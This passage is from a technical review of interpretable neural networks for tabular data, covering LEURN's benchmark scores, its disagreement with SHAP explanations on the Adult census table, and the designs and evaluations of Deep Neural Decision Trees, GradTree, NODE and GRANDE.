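The last column counts individual tables, including the ten with numerical predictions, and leaves out ties. LEURN's results on those ten tables, measured by the typical size of the error, vary a lot. It had the lowest error of all twelve methods on house prices, about 30,400 dollars, compared with 32,900 for the next best and 42,800 for the ordinary network. On the cost of insurance claims, its error was 2,061, compared with 1,887 for CatBoost, and only two nearest-neighbour methods did worse. LEURN beat the ordinary network on seven of the ten tables, lost on two and tied on one.

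Aytekin concludes that LEURN is comparable to the best methods and sometimes better. Nearly matching them is a good result for a single, readable network whose every test uses one feature, but the methods rank in a fairly consistent order, which the word "comparable" obscures.

 

CatBoost did better than LEURN on 19 of the 30 tables, and SAINT did better on 25. LEURN's lead over CatBoost on the tables with several classes comes from one forest-cover table with 581,012 rows, where LEURN scored 0.963 and CatBoost 0.871. A random forest scored 0.953 on that table, so CatBoost looks poorly tuned there. On the other tables with several classes, CatBoost leads by 0.003.

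Some of the copied scores differ from those in the 2022 workshop version of the SAINT paper. Aytekin gives XGBoost, another boosting method, a mean AUC of 0.848, just below LEURN, but the workshop version gives it 0.859. For LightGBM, a third boosting method, Aytekin gives 0.851 and the workshop version gives 0.855. By the workshop figures, LEURN comes fifth on the yes-or-no tables, behind SAINT and all three boosting methods.

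### Mixed features or many branches?

Aytekin had hoped that these results would show whether networks trail tree-based methods because they mix features or because their branches multiply. LEURN keeps the branches but does not mix features, and on the yes-or-no tables it closes three quarters of the gap between the ordinary network (0.820) and CatBoost (0.860). Taken at face value, this means that mixing features is the main reason networks trail.

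However, the ordinary network is a weak baseline. Somepalli and colleagues gave it two hidden layers of 200 and 100 units and the same learning rate on every table, and tuned only the length of the vectors that represent categories. They mention no dropout for it. LEURN's depth, k and dropout rate were tuned for each table.

The pattern of wins suggests that this mattered. Four tables account for about 95% of LEURN's lead in AUC, and three of them have few rows for their number of columns. One, a heart-rhythm table, has 452 rows and 280 columns. Dropout helps most on tables like these. On the other six tables, the two networks are within 0.007 of each other. Among the tables with several classes, nearly four fifths of the lead comes from one table of 736 eucalyptus plantings, where the ordinary network scored 0.388, below even the nearest-neighbour methods. Without that table, the lead shrinks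 from 0.032 to 0.008. Aytekin's own review of earlier work cites a finding that ordinary networks outperform many alternatives when they have the right regularisation (restraints on training, such as dropout).

SAINT's results also fit the explanation poorly. SAINT mixes features and still matches or beats the tree ensembles on average, so mixing alone cannot be enough to make a network perform worse than they do. But SAINT differs from an ordinary network in many other ways, so its success doesn't show that mixing is harmless.

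No experiment compares the same network with and without the restriction. This would be easy to do by multiplying the normalised features by a matrix before LEURN's first equation, so that each test compares a mixture of features with its threshold, and leaving the layers, the gradient, the search and the splits unchanged. If the matrix were a fixed random rotation, the network would have no extra weights to learn. The rotated crescents come closest to this comparison, because rotating the data amounts to feeding LEURN mixed features. But they have only two features, and the published averages pool the rotated and unrotated runs.

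After presenting the benchmark, Aytekin does not return to the question of how the restriction affects generalisation. The scores show that a network restricted to one-feature tests can stay close to strong methods on many real tabular datasets, but they don't measure how much the restriction harms generalisation.

### The simplified code

The benchmark scores come from the published version of LEURN, but the code available since 2024 is simpler. Deepcause states that this code always uses a two-valued tanh "with no degradation in performance", but gives no figures. If this is right, the larger values of k were unnecessary on real tables. That would help readers, because two-way answers give the shortest list of limits per layer.

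The half-moon results are compatible with the statement but don't settle it. At a depth of 1, k = 2 had about three times the error of k = 20, while at a depth of 3 both were perfect. Extra layers can evidently make up for fewer regions, but they also lengthen the path. Aytekin does not list the depth and k that the search selected for each of the 30 tables, so the paper doesn't show how readable the networks that produced the scores were.

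The inconsistent numbering of k is also confusing. The benchmark search starts at k = 1, which cannot mean a single region, because a network with one region gives every case the same prediction, and changing its depth would make no difference to the search results. The search may have used the code's numbering, in which k = 1 means two-way answers. Its k = 2 would then mean something different from the k = 2 used for the crescents.

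As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated the scores of either version of LEURN. Deepcause says that top performance requires the thorough search over settings described in the paper, so a quick run of the public code would not be a fair check.

### Two explanations of one prediction

Aytekin also used one of the 30 tables, Adult, to compare LEURN's explanations with those of a popular outside method. The table describes 48,842 people from a United States census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. For one person whom LEURN placed in the higher group, Aytekin lists each feature's contribution in the output layer next to its score from SHAP, a method that explains a finished model by changing its inputs. The two have opposite signs for five of the 14 features, the first five below:

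| Feature | This person | LEURN's contribution | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native country | United States | +0.12 | −0.99 |
| Education | bachelor's degree | +0.19 | −0.25 |
| Employer | state government | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| Race | white | +0.01 | −0.10 |
| Weekly hours | 40 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Education, as a number | 13 | +0.20 | +0.58 |
| Occupation | executive or manager | +0.30 | +0.18 |
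| Marital status | married | +0.17 | +0.76 |
| Age | 67 to 71 | +0.12 | +0.98 |
| Capital gain | any amount in the data | −0.09 | −0.20 |

SHAP and LEURN's contributions measure different quantities, so a deviation between them does not show that SHAP is inaccurate. Aytekin argues that it does, on the grounds that LEURN's contributions are exact.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output when nothing is known about the person, and reveals the features one at a time. A feature's score is the change in expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over all possible orders. For a model with M features, the score of feature i is

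φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of other features, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The scores add up to the difference between the person's output and the base value.

A model needs a value for every feature, so SHAP has to fill in the unknown ones. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe several ways to do this, such as taking the values from one fixed baseline case or from randomly chosen rows of a background dataset. The choice heavily influences the scores. They also point out that the simplest exact contribution, a feature's weight times its value in a linear model, is implicitly a comparison with a value of zero. If the features are independent, SHAP's score for the same feature is the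 weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average.

Signs can therefore differ without any error. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows this with a model that adds four features, here with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a background of zeros, the SHAP scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4. With a background of 100 random points between 0 and 10, they are all negative, from −3.85 to −0.93, because most of the random values are larger. Both sets correctly account for the output of 10.

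The same thing happens in the small LEURN network for loans. The applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 had an output of 0.45, or a 61% chance of repayment. Suppose SHAP uses a single baseline applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 25, whose output is −2.25. Changing the income first adds 1.46, and changing the debt then adds 1.25. In the other order, the debt adds 1.79 and the income 0.91. The averages are in the second row of this table, and the third row uses a different baseline:

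| Method | Income | Debt | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEURN's contributions | +0.67 | −0.22 | the output, 0.45 |
| SHAP, baseline with income 30 and debt 25 | +1.18 | +1.52 | the rise from −2.25 to 0.45 |
| SHAP, baseline with income 50 and debt 5 | 0 | −1.56 | the fall from 2.01 to 0.45 |

LEURN's −0.22 is the exact amount that debt adds to the model's output. It would still be wrong to tell the applicant that a debt of 10 counted slightly against the loan, because it counted strongly in favour compared with a debt of 25 and strongly against compared with a debt of 5. Unlike LEURN's contributions, the SHAP scores also include the effect of debt on later thresholds.

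SHAP's scores for the Adult example may still be poor. Aytekin does not say what background data they use, and it seems to be unusual. LEURN's 14 contributions add up to 1.054, which a sigmoid turns into a 74% chance of high earnings, and the SHAP scores add up to 1.055. Unless someone rescaled the SHAP scores to match, their base value must be almost exactly zero, which corresponds to a 50% chance. Only about a quarter of the people in the data earn more than 50,000 dollars, so a representative sample should give a base value well below zero.

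The score of −0.99 for being from the United States also suggests that the background was not a representative sample of the data. About nine in ten people in the data are from the United States, so with a representative sample, replacing this person's country would usually change nothing. The remaining tenth of replacements would have to shift the output by about 10 on average to produce such a score. The background more likely contained few or no Americans. It could have been a single artificial baseline, for example.

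Even with a documented background, the scores would depend on the version of SHAP. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that different versions give very different results, and that some assign scores to features the model never uses. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) identifies the random sampling of feature combinations as another source of variation. One set of SHAP scores with an unknown background is therefore a weak standard for judging LEURN, and SHAP can't be judged by LEURN's contributions either.

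LEURN and SHAP give education similar total scores, +0.39 and +0.33, but divide the credit differently between its two columns, which hold the same information, once as a label and once as a number. LEURN gives the columns +0.19 and +0.20, while SHAP gives them −0.25 and +0.58. SHAP can separate the columns only by feeding the network impossible combinations, such as a bachelor's degree with the education number of a school leaver. These combinations may fall in boxes without training data, where LEURN's thresholds are extrapolations.

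For questions about this person, the limits of the box are more useful than either column of scores. The limits for capital gain are about −1.4 million and 7.4 million dollars, which is wider than the range in the data, so changing the capital gain alone cannot change the prediction, even though both methods give it a negative score. Aytekin suggests treating such a contribution as part of the constant for that group. By contrast, weekly hours must lie between 39.91 and 40.52 and the education number between 12.83 and 13.13. Since both features are whole numbers, they must be exactly 40 and exactly 13. A person who works 41 hours is in a different box, and this explanation doesn't show what LEURN would predict there.

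## Deep Neural Decision Trees: sorting every feature into bins

*Deep Neural Decision Trees* (Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales, 2018) describes an older and simpler design than LEURN. It uses the same thresholds for every input, while in LEURN the answer to one test can move the threshold of the next. The thresholds, called cut points, sort each feature into a few bins. This divides the data into a grid in which each combination of bins has its own prediction. Gradient descent adjusts all the cut points and predictions together, whereas the usual algorithms for growing trees choose one test at a time and never revisit it. Despite its name, the network (DNDT for short) is not deep, because a single layer does all the testing, and it takes about 20 lines of code.

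### Placing one feature in a bin

Suppose a feature x has n cut points, β₁ to βₙ, in ascending order. They divide its range into n + 1 bins. The network computes a score for each bin and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

shares = softmax((w x + b) / τ)

w = (1, 2, …, n + 1)

b = (0, −β₁, −β₁ − β₂, …, −β₁ − … − βₙ)

The multipliers in w never change, so training moves only the cut points. The temperature τ controls how sharply softmax favours the highest score.

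The formula works because the scores of neighbouring bins differ by x − βᵢ, where βᵢ is the cut point between them. The scores rise from bin to bin while the cut points are below x and fall once they are above it, so the bin that contains x has the highest score. Training can push one cut point past another, so the program sorts them before each prediction.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with cut points at 0.33 and 0.66, which give the scores x, 2x − 0.33 and 3x − 0.99. At x = 0.5, the scores are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.51. The middle bin wins, but its share depends heavily on the temperature:

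| Temperature | Below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.66 | Above 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 37% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 72% | 15% |
| 0.01 | under 0.0001% | over 99.9999% | under 0.0001% |

Even at a temperature of 0.01, the tests stay soft close to a cut point. At x = 0.34, the middle bin gets 73% of the weight and the lowest bin 27%. With one cut point, the formula reduces to a sigmoid of (x − β)/τ, the standard soft test. Yang and colleagues suggest lowering the temperature gradually during training, or using a straight-through gradient for truly hard bins.

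### One leaf for every combination

To combine the features, DNDT uses the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next. Take a loan applicant and one cut point per feature, at 40 for income and 25 for debt, in thousands of dollars. Suppose the income layer outputs (0.1, 0.9) for low and high, and the debt layer outputs (0.8, 0.2). The product is (0.08, 0.02, 0.72, 0.18), with one entry for each leaf:

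| | Debt not above 25 (0.8) | Debt above 25 (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Income not above 40 (0.1) | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Income above 40 (0.9) | 0.72 | 0.18 |

If the bins were hard, with (0, 1) for income and (1, 0) for debt, the product would be (0, 0, 1, 0), which selects the leaf for high income and low debt. A final layer of weights then converts the leaf shares into class scores.

Yang and colleagues write that any setting of the weights corresponds to a specific decision tree. With soft bins the correspondence is only approximate, and the approximation gets worse as features are added. If each of 12 features puts 90% in the favoured one of its two bins, the favoured leaf receives 0.9¹², or 28%, and the other 4,095 leaves receive the rest.

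With one cut point per feature, each feature doubles the number of leaves, so 12 features give 4,096 leaves and 20 give 1,048,576. With two cut points, each feature triples the number, so 12 features give 3¹², or 531,441.

DNDT learns each leaf's scores separately, whereas LEURN computes its predictions from shared weights. If the bins are hard, a leaf that no past borrower reached keeps its random initial scores, and a new applicant who lands there gets a meaningless prediction. Soft bins help a little, because training on borrowers in neighbouring leaves also adjusts the empty leaf's scores.

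Yang and colleagues call the growth in leaves a key drawback, and *NCART* (2023), which presents another tree-like network for tabular data, repeats the objection. For data with more than 12 features, Yang and colleagues trained ten trees, each on ten randomly chosen features, and combined their predictions by voting. They acknowledge that this sacrifices interpretability. Each prediction depends on ten trees with 1,024 leaves each, so no single path explains it. They also note that the number of occupied leaves grows much more slowly than the total, so a program could store only the occupied ones, but they did not build that version.

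### The comparison of 2018

Yang and colleagues compared DNDT with an ordinary decision tree and a neural network on 14 public datasets. They count 5 wins for DNDT, 7 for the tree and 5 for the neural network. The tree should have 8, because all three methods reached 100% on the Iris flower data and only the tree wasn't credited with a win. Excluding ties, the tree won 7 datasets and the other two methods won 2 each. DNDT's two were Titanic survival (80.4% against 79.0% for the tree) and flight delays (78.4% against 78.3% for the neural network).

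On the four datasets that needed the ensemble, the results were mostly poor:

| Dataset | Features | DNDT ensemble (%) | Decision tree (%) | Neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Segmentation | 19 | 70.6 | 96.1 | 48.1 |
| German Credit Data | 20 | 70.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| Connect-4 | 42 | 66.9 | 77.7 | 75.7 |
| Covertype | 54 | 49.0 | 93.9 | 49.0 |

Always predicting the most common class would score about 70% on German Credit Data, 66% on Connect-4 and 49% on Covertype, so the ensemble had learned almost nothing on these three datasets. The random choice of features probably explains much of the Covertype failure. Each of the ten trees uses ten features, so a given feature appears in about two trees on average, and the other eight trees can outvote them. About one feature in eight appears in no tree.

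Yang and colleagues did not tune the three methods, and they call the result "only indicative". On every dataset, DNDT had one cut point per feature, the neural network had two hidden layers of 50 units, and the tree used fixed settings. The neural network is an especially weak baseline, since it scored 49.0% on Covertype, the forest-cover table on which LEURN later reached 96.3%. Its 100% on 201,669 rows of consumer credit data is equally hard to believe and probably reflects an error in the data. DNDT's slight lead over the neural network in the overall ranking is therefore weak evidence of any benefit from one-feature tests.

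### Cut points that leave the data

The formula lets a cut point move outside the range of its feature. When that happens, every row falls on the same side and the test has no effect. Yang and colleagues tried one to five cut points per feature on four small datasets and counted how many still separated at least one row from the others. As they allowed more cut points, the share that did so fell, while accuracy rose at first and then levelled off.

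*Deep Neural Decision Trees* concludes that DNDT regularises itself, and the number of leaves makes this more striking than the paper suggests. The Pima diabetes data has 768 patients and eight features, so five cut points per feature produce a grid of 6⁸ leaves, about 1.7 million, yet accuracy did not collapse. Idle cut points make most of those leaves unreachable for any case within the range of the training data.

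When all of a feature's cut points are idle, the network ignores the feature. Over ten runs on data about survival after breast cancer surgery, DNDT ignored two of the three features every time, including the one the ordinary tree ranked first. It still scored 70.9%, compared with 66.1% for the tree. Yang and colleagues propose measuring how unimportant a feature is by counting the runs in which DNDT ignores it.

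That reading is risky, because a cut point can get stuck. At a temperature of 0.01, if a cut point lies 0.1 above the feature's largest value, at most 0.005% of any row falls in the bin above it, so the gradient that could bring the cut point back is close to zero. An unlucky initial value or one large training step could therefore switch off a useful feature permanently. Yang and colleagues left the cause of the self-regularisation to future work.

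### A threshold that cannot depend on the branch

In *GradTree*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2023) introduced a later method for training one-feature trees by gradient descent. They object that DNDT scales poorly with the number of features and that its Kronecker product prevents a path from testing the same feature twice with different thresholds. They say such repeated tests can be crucial for accuracy.

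The second objection is strictly true only when each feature has one cut point. With cut points at 10 and 25, the middle debt bin has both a lower and an upper limit, so its path contains two debt thresholds. But however many cut points it has, DNDT cannot make a threshold depend on the branch. The bank's first tree tested debt against 25 for high incomes and against 10 for low ones. DNDT can reproduce that tree only by making both cuts for everyone, which gives six leaves instead of four, including two pairs that should give the same prediction. It has to learn the prediction for each leaf separately, from the borrowers in that leaf.

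The number of redundant leaves grows quickly with depth. A tree four tests deep has 16 leaves and up to 15 different tests. If each test uses a different feature, a DNDT needs 2¹⁵, or 32,768, leaves to represent the same tree. Yang and colleagues are right that every decision tree has a matching DNDT, but the DNDT can be far larger than the original tree.

Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), repeats both objections and adds that DNDT's splits are soft without modification. It also lists the choice of feature as something DNDT does not learn. That is right about the structure, since every path includes every feature, but a feature drops out of the whole tree if all its cut points are idle.

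### Later tests with tuned settings

In *Learning Binary Decision Trees by Argmin Differentiation* (Zantedeschi, Kusner and Niculae, 2020), DNDT performed poorly even after a search over temperatures and over one or two cut points per feature. On data about clicks on web links, DNDT was wrong 48.7% of the time, close to a coin toss, with 4,096 parameters. CART, the standard algorithm that grows a tree one test at a time, was wrong 34.3% of the time with 12 parameters. Both methods use one-feature tests, so that restriction cannot explain the difference.

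DNDT ran out of memory on Higgs, a physics dataset with 28 features. One cut point per feature gives 268 million leaves, so storing the leaf shares for a single row takes about 1 gigabyte at 32-bit precision. Zantedeschi and colleagues trained on 512 rows at a time, which would need about 550 gigabytes, but their machine had only 64 gigabytes.

Marton and colleagues tested DNDT on 16 datasets with at most 12 features. They tuned the temperature and learning rate, fixed one cut point per feature and made the splits hard for prediction. Their measure is the macro F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives every class equal weight, with 1 as a perfect score. DNDT beat CART on 4 of the 16 datasets. The averages over the datasets on which both methods ran are:

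| | DNDT, training data | DNDT, new data | CART, training data | CART, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes (9 datasets) | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.914 | 0.777 |
| Several classes (7 datasets) | 0.761 | 0.522 | 0.952 | 0.587 |

Marton reports the same experiments and takes DNDT's small gap between performance on training data and on new data as a sign that gradient training resists overfitting. On two-class problems, the thesis reports a gap of 0.039 for DNDT and 0.183 for CART. But the CART figure also covers 13 wider datasets that DNDT could not handle. On the nine datasets they share, CART's gap is 0.137. DNDT's gap is smaller mainly because it fits the training data less well. Generalisation depends on performance on new cases, where DNDT is still slightly worse than CART.

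Soft binning during training may have helped on some of these datasets. For loan approval and heart failure, the search selected a temperature of 1, and DNDT scored 0.694 and 0.754, up from 0.475 and 0.580 with default settings. The search also changed the learning rate, so temperature may not explain all of the improvement, but the gains show how much the untuned 2018 results could have understated the method.

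The trees were also large, with Marton and colleagues reporting an average size of 887 for DNDT on the two-class datasets, compared with 67 for CART. The DNDT sizes match the formula 2^n + 2n, where n is the number of features, which counts every leaf whether or not any training case reaches it. Their echocardiogram data has 8 features and 132 patients, so at least 124 of the 256 leaves are empty. Marton and colleagues removed the empty branches from their own trees but describe pruning a DNDT as non-trivial, because every branch shares the same cut points. With hard bins, one could still write the grid out as an ordinary tree and skip each test that sends all remaining training cases the same way. That tree would have at most one leaf per training case, but it would change the predictions for new cases that used to land in empty leaves.

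## GradTree and GRANDE: one-feature trees trained by gradient descent

GradTree drops the grid of Deep Neural Decision Trees and trains an ordinary decision tree, in which each node has its own feature and threshold. A node reached by high-income examples can test debt against 25 while its neighbour tests debt against 10 or tests a different feature. Gradient descent adjusts all the nodes and leaves together, and every test compares one feature with one threshold throughout training.

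### A tree written as a sum

Marton and colleagues start from a full tree of depth d, which has 2^d − 1 nodes and 2^d leaves. Each test outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. Take a tree of depth 2 whose root gives the answer s₁, with a second test s₂ on the yes side and s₃ on the no side. If the leaf values are λ₁ to λ₄, then

output = s₁s₂λ₁ + s₁(1 − s₂)λ₂ + (1 − s₁)s₃λ₃ + (1 − s₁)(1 − s₃)λ₄.

For any applicant, one of the four products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the sum selects one leaf. A tree of depth d works the same way, with d factors in each product. For classification, each leaf holds one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

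The hard step at the threshold and the choice of feature in this formula both block gradient descent. A node tests either feature 3 or feature 4, for example, so the choice cannot change gradually. GradTree therefore stores two matrices, each with a row for every node and a column for every feature. One holds scores that determine which feature each node tests, and the other holds thresholds. A tree of depth 10 on 20 features needs 40,920 of these numbers, plus the leaves, although the finished tree uses only one feature and one threshold per node.

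To choose a node's feature, GradTree first applies entmax, a relative of softmax that can give a feature a share of exactly zero. A hardmax then sets the largest share to 1 and the others to 0. To test the applicant's value for that feature, GradTree subtracts the threshold, passes the difference through the logistic function (the sigmoid), and rounds the result to 0 or 1. The gradient computation skips both the hardmax and the rounding, so every node has two straight-through gradients.

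### One node with three features

Suppose a node in a loan tree can test income, savings or debt. GradTree rescales every feature to a bell curve, so 0 is the median and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The first three rows of this table belong to the node, with made-up numbers, and the fourth to one applicant:

| | Income | Savings | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature score | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
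| Share after entmax | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Stored threshold | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Applicant's value | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Computed effect of raising the threshold | −0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Computed effect of raising the score | −0.16 | +0.16 | 0 |

A common version of entmax halves each score, subtracts a constant and squares whatever is still positive, with the constant chosen so that the shares add up to 1. Here the constant is −0.2, which gives income a share of 0.8² = 0.64, savings 0.6² = 0.36 and debt 0. The hardmax picks income. The applicant's income of 0.2 is 0.3 below the threshold of 0.5. The logistic function of −0.3 is 0.43, which rounds to 0, so the answer to "income at least 0.5" is no.

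Suppose this applicant did repay. The leaf on the no side gives repayment a score of −0.4, and the leaf the applicant would have reached after a yes gives it 0.9. Because the tree's output is a sum of products, its derivative with respect to this answer is the difference between the two scores, 1.3. Training multiplies this by 0.24, the slope of the logistic function at −0.3, to get the last two rows of the table.

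The updates in both rows move the tree towards answering yes. Training lowers the income threshold. It also raises the score for savings and lowers the score for income, because a savings test at −0.3 would have given this applicant the better answer. If enough applicants produce similar updates, the score for savings exceeds the score for income, and the node switches to testing savings.

The savings and debt thresholds do not move, because the hardmax multiplied them by zero. The debt score does not move either, because its entmax share is zero. Nodes off the applicant's path are not updated for this applicant, because every product that contains them also contains a zero from a node higher in the tree.

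The separate thresholds matter when the node switches features. If the node had only one threshold, it would test savings against 0.5, the value that training had fitted to income. With a threshold per feature, savings resumes at −0.3 and income keeps its 0.5 in case the node switches back. Marton and colleagues describe this as a memory. A drawback is that a feature the node has never selected is judged by its random initial threshold, even if a different cut would make it the best choice.

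GradTree also lacks LEURN's shared weights. Each node learns its own row of numbers from the training cases that reach it, as in an ordinary tree, so a branch that no training case reaches learns nothing. Marton and colleagues mention sharing parameters as a possible improvement.

### Mixed tests that harden during training

NODE (Neural Oblivious Decision Ensembles), which Popov, Morozov and Babenko introduced in 2019, stops after entmax. As Marton describes it, each NODE test compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, using the weights from entmax. For the node above, the sum would be 0.64 × income + 0.36 × savings, or 0.45 for this applicant. NODE also softens the test by splitting the applicant's weight between the two branches. With a threshold of 0.5 and a temperature of 1, about 48% would go to the yes branch and 52% to the no branch. NODE's trees are oblivious, meaning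 that all nodes on one level share the same test, so a tree of depth 6 has six tests instead of 63.

A NODE test can still end up using only one feature, because this version of entmax gives a feature all the weight if its score is at least 2 higher than every other score. But nothing in NODE's training pushes the scores that far apart.

NODE-GAM, a 2021 variant of NODE by Chun-Hao Chang, Rich Caruana and Anna Goldenberg, divides the scores by a temperature that falls during training, so the tests start as mixtures of features and finish as one-feature tests. In the example, income's share rises from 64% at a temperature of 1 to 77% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.2. Marton notes that NODE-GAM is less accurate than NODE, but the difference can't be attributed to one-feature tests alone. NODE-GAM is also a generalised additive model, which adds up separate effects of the features and so leaves out most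 interactions between them.

Annealing, the gradual lowering of the temperature, is therefore a rival to GradTree's straight-through choice of feature. Marton and colleagues put both into the same trees, along with a third method, straight-through Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores before picking the highest. The figures are average macro F1 scores on new data, with tuned settings, over 22 datasets with two classes and 14 with more:

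| How a node chooses its feature | Two classes | Several classes |
|---|---|---|
| Entmax and hardmax, straight-through | 0.771 | 0.699 |
| Annealing | 0.759 | 0.601 |
| Gumbel-softmax, straight-through | 0.569 | 0.297 |

Adding noise to the choice of feature suits trees poorly. If the root picks a different feature for one training step, training examples reach subtrees that were fitted to other examples, which disrupts every level below. Annealing performs nearly as well as GradTree on two-class problems but much worse on problems with more classes, so on two-class problems it matters little whether each test uses one feature from the start of training or only at the end.

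### Where growing a tree one test at a time goes wrong

CART chooses the root test that best separates the classes immediately. This fails when a feature is useful mainly because it changes what a later test should be.

Marton built a small example from simplified Titanic passenger data, in which passengers with cheap tickets survive if they are under 18.5 or over 80.5, and those with expensive tickets survive if they are between 34.5 and 56.5. Fare has to come first because the right age limits depend on it, but CART splits on age first because a single age split separates the survivors better. CART's tree classifies 85% of the passengers correctly, while GradTree splits on fare first and classifies them all correctly with five tests. These are training passengers, and a larger greedy tree could also have separated them, so the example shows that GradTree can find a compact tree but doesn't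 test how well it classifies new passengers.

The Echocardiogram data, on one-year survival after a heart attack, has the same structure. CART splits first on the wall-motion score, a measure of how well the heart muscle moves. GradTree splits first on pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) and then on the wall-motion score, with a different threshold on each side. On new patients, GradTree scores 0.658 and CART 0.555.

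The training scores complicate this explanation. CART reaches 0.981 on the patients it learned from and GradTree only 0.827, so greedy growth found a tree that fits the training data better than GradTree's but generalised poorly to the test patients. The comparison is also noisy. Each test set has about 26 of the 132 patients, and both methods' scores have a standard deviation of 0.11 across the ten runs.

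### Single trees on 36 datasets

Marton and colleagues compared GradTree with CART and two other ways of avoiding greedy growth. Optimal trees come from a near-exhaustive search, here a program called DL8.5, for the tree with the best training score. Genetic trees come from a process of random variation and selection. All the trees have hard one-feature tests, so the comparison concerns training methods and not the restriction itself. These are the average scores:

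| | Two classes, training data | Two classes, new data | Several classes, training data | Several classes, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradTree | 0.823 | 0.771 | 0.873 | 0.699 |
| CART | 0.938 | 0.755 | 0.968 | 0.722 |
| Optimal trees | 0.925 | 0.723 | 0.894 | 0.634 |
| Genetic trees | 0.874 | 0.670 | 0.804 | 0.547 |

On the 22 two-class datasets, GradTree has the best score of all the methods on 13 and CART on 6. Compared with CART alone, GradTree scores higher on 14. On the 14 datasets with more than two classes, CART scores higher than GradTree on 9, by as much as 0.866 to 0.638 on a steel-annealing dataset. Marton and colleagues attribute this to the size of GradTree's matrices, since every extra feature adds parameters to each node and every extra class adds parameters to each leaf.

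GradTree also beats Deep Neural Decision Trees on 12 of the 16 datasets with few enough features for both methods. Both use gradient descent and one-feature tests, so GradTree probably does better because it can choose features and adapt thresholds to each branch.

Tuning seems to have hurt CART on the datasets with several classes, where it averages 0.722 with tuning and 0.738 with its default settings. GradTree drops from 0.699 to 0.638 without tuning, so CART's lead there grows from 0.02 to 0.10. The optimal trees were also at a disadvantage. DL8.5 accepts only yes-or-no inputs, so each numerical feature had to be split into five bins, and the search was feasible only down to a depth of four. On one dataset of gene sequences, it had found no tree after an hour. GradTree took 35 seconds on average and CART less than one.

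### Does joint training reduce overfitting?

The paper's direct evidence on generalisation is the gap between performance on training data and on new data. On two-class problems, this gap is 0.051 for GradTree, 0.183 for CART and about 0.20 for the other two methods. GradTree fits the training data less closely and does slightly better on new data, as one would expect from a method that overfits less.

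Some of the gaps, however, are too large to be ordinary overfitting. On the Adult census table, the genetic trees score 0.932 in training and 0.464 on new data. Genetic trees in this comparison have about seven nodes on average, too few to memorise tens of thousands of people. The optimal trees, with at most four levels, score 0.967 in training on the same table, so something in the training data must have revealed the labels.

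The probable cause is the way categories were encoded. Marton and colleagues used leave-one-out encoding, which replaces a row's category with the average outcome of the other training rows in that category. If 60 of 100 past borrowers in an occupation repaid, a borrower who repaid gets the code 59/99, or 0.596, and a borrower who defaulted gets 60/99, or 0.606. A single test at 0.60 then separates the two groups perfectly in the training data, but it can't distinguish between new applicants, who all get the code 0.600. Greedy and exhaustive searches find such cuts easily. GradTree was trained on the same data, and its gap may be smaller partly because it misses them.

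Another distortion affects datasets in which the rarer of two classes made up less than a quarter of the cases. Their training data also included artificial cases, which a method called SMOTE creates by interpolating between real ones. A tree can fit these artificial cases without learning anything about real ones.

Six of the two-class tables contain only numerical measurements, so the encoding cannot have affected them. They cover blood donors, banknotes, raisins, rice grains, breast tumours and spam. On new data, GradTree averages 0.865 and CART 0.863. The gaps are 0.027 for GradTree and 0.055 for CART, but nearly all of the difference between them comes from the blood donor table, whose classes are imbalanced. On the other five tables, the gaps are 0.021 and 0.022.

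The evidence that joint training protects a single tree from overfitting is therefore much weaker than the headline figures suggest. In these experiments, GradTree beats CART by an average of 0.016 on new two-class data, but part of that advantage may arise because GradTree is harmed less by an encoding that a careful analyst would avoid. Repeating the comparison with a different encoding would be easy and would settle this.

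GradTree loses its advantage over CART on harder data. Marton ran both with default settings on 19 two-class datasets chosen to be difficult for simple models, some with hundreds of features. A single GradTree scored 0.725 on average and CART scored 0.749, with CART ahead on 13 of the 19 datasets.

### GRANDE: many trees with a weight for every leaf

*GRANDE* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to an ensemble of trees. Each gradient step adjusts every tree, whereas boosting leaves earlier trees unchanged. Each tree uses only some of the features and rows, which keeps its matrices small. Training occasionally disables random trees so that the ensemble does not come to depend on any single tree.

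GRANDE also changes how training treats the threshold. Predictions still use a hard test, but the gradient comes from a scaled softsign function,

S(z) = ½ (z / (1 + |z|) + 1),

where z is the feature's value minus the threshold. Its slope at the threshold is 0.5, twice that of the logistic function. One standard deviation away it is smaller, 0.125 against 0.197, and at a distance of five it is larger again, 0.014 against 0.007. Marton and colleagues emphasise that distant cases keep some influence. But few cases lie that far out once features follow a bell curve, so the stronger pull of cases close to the threshold may matter more. With softsign, GRANDE averages 0.807 on the 19 datasets, compared with 0.796 for the logistic function. In single trees, Marton saw no significant difference.

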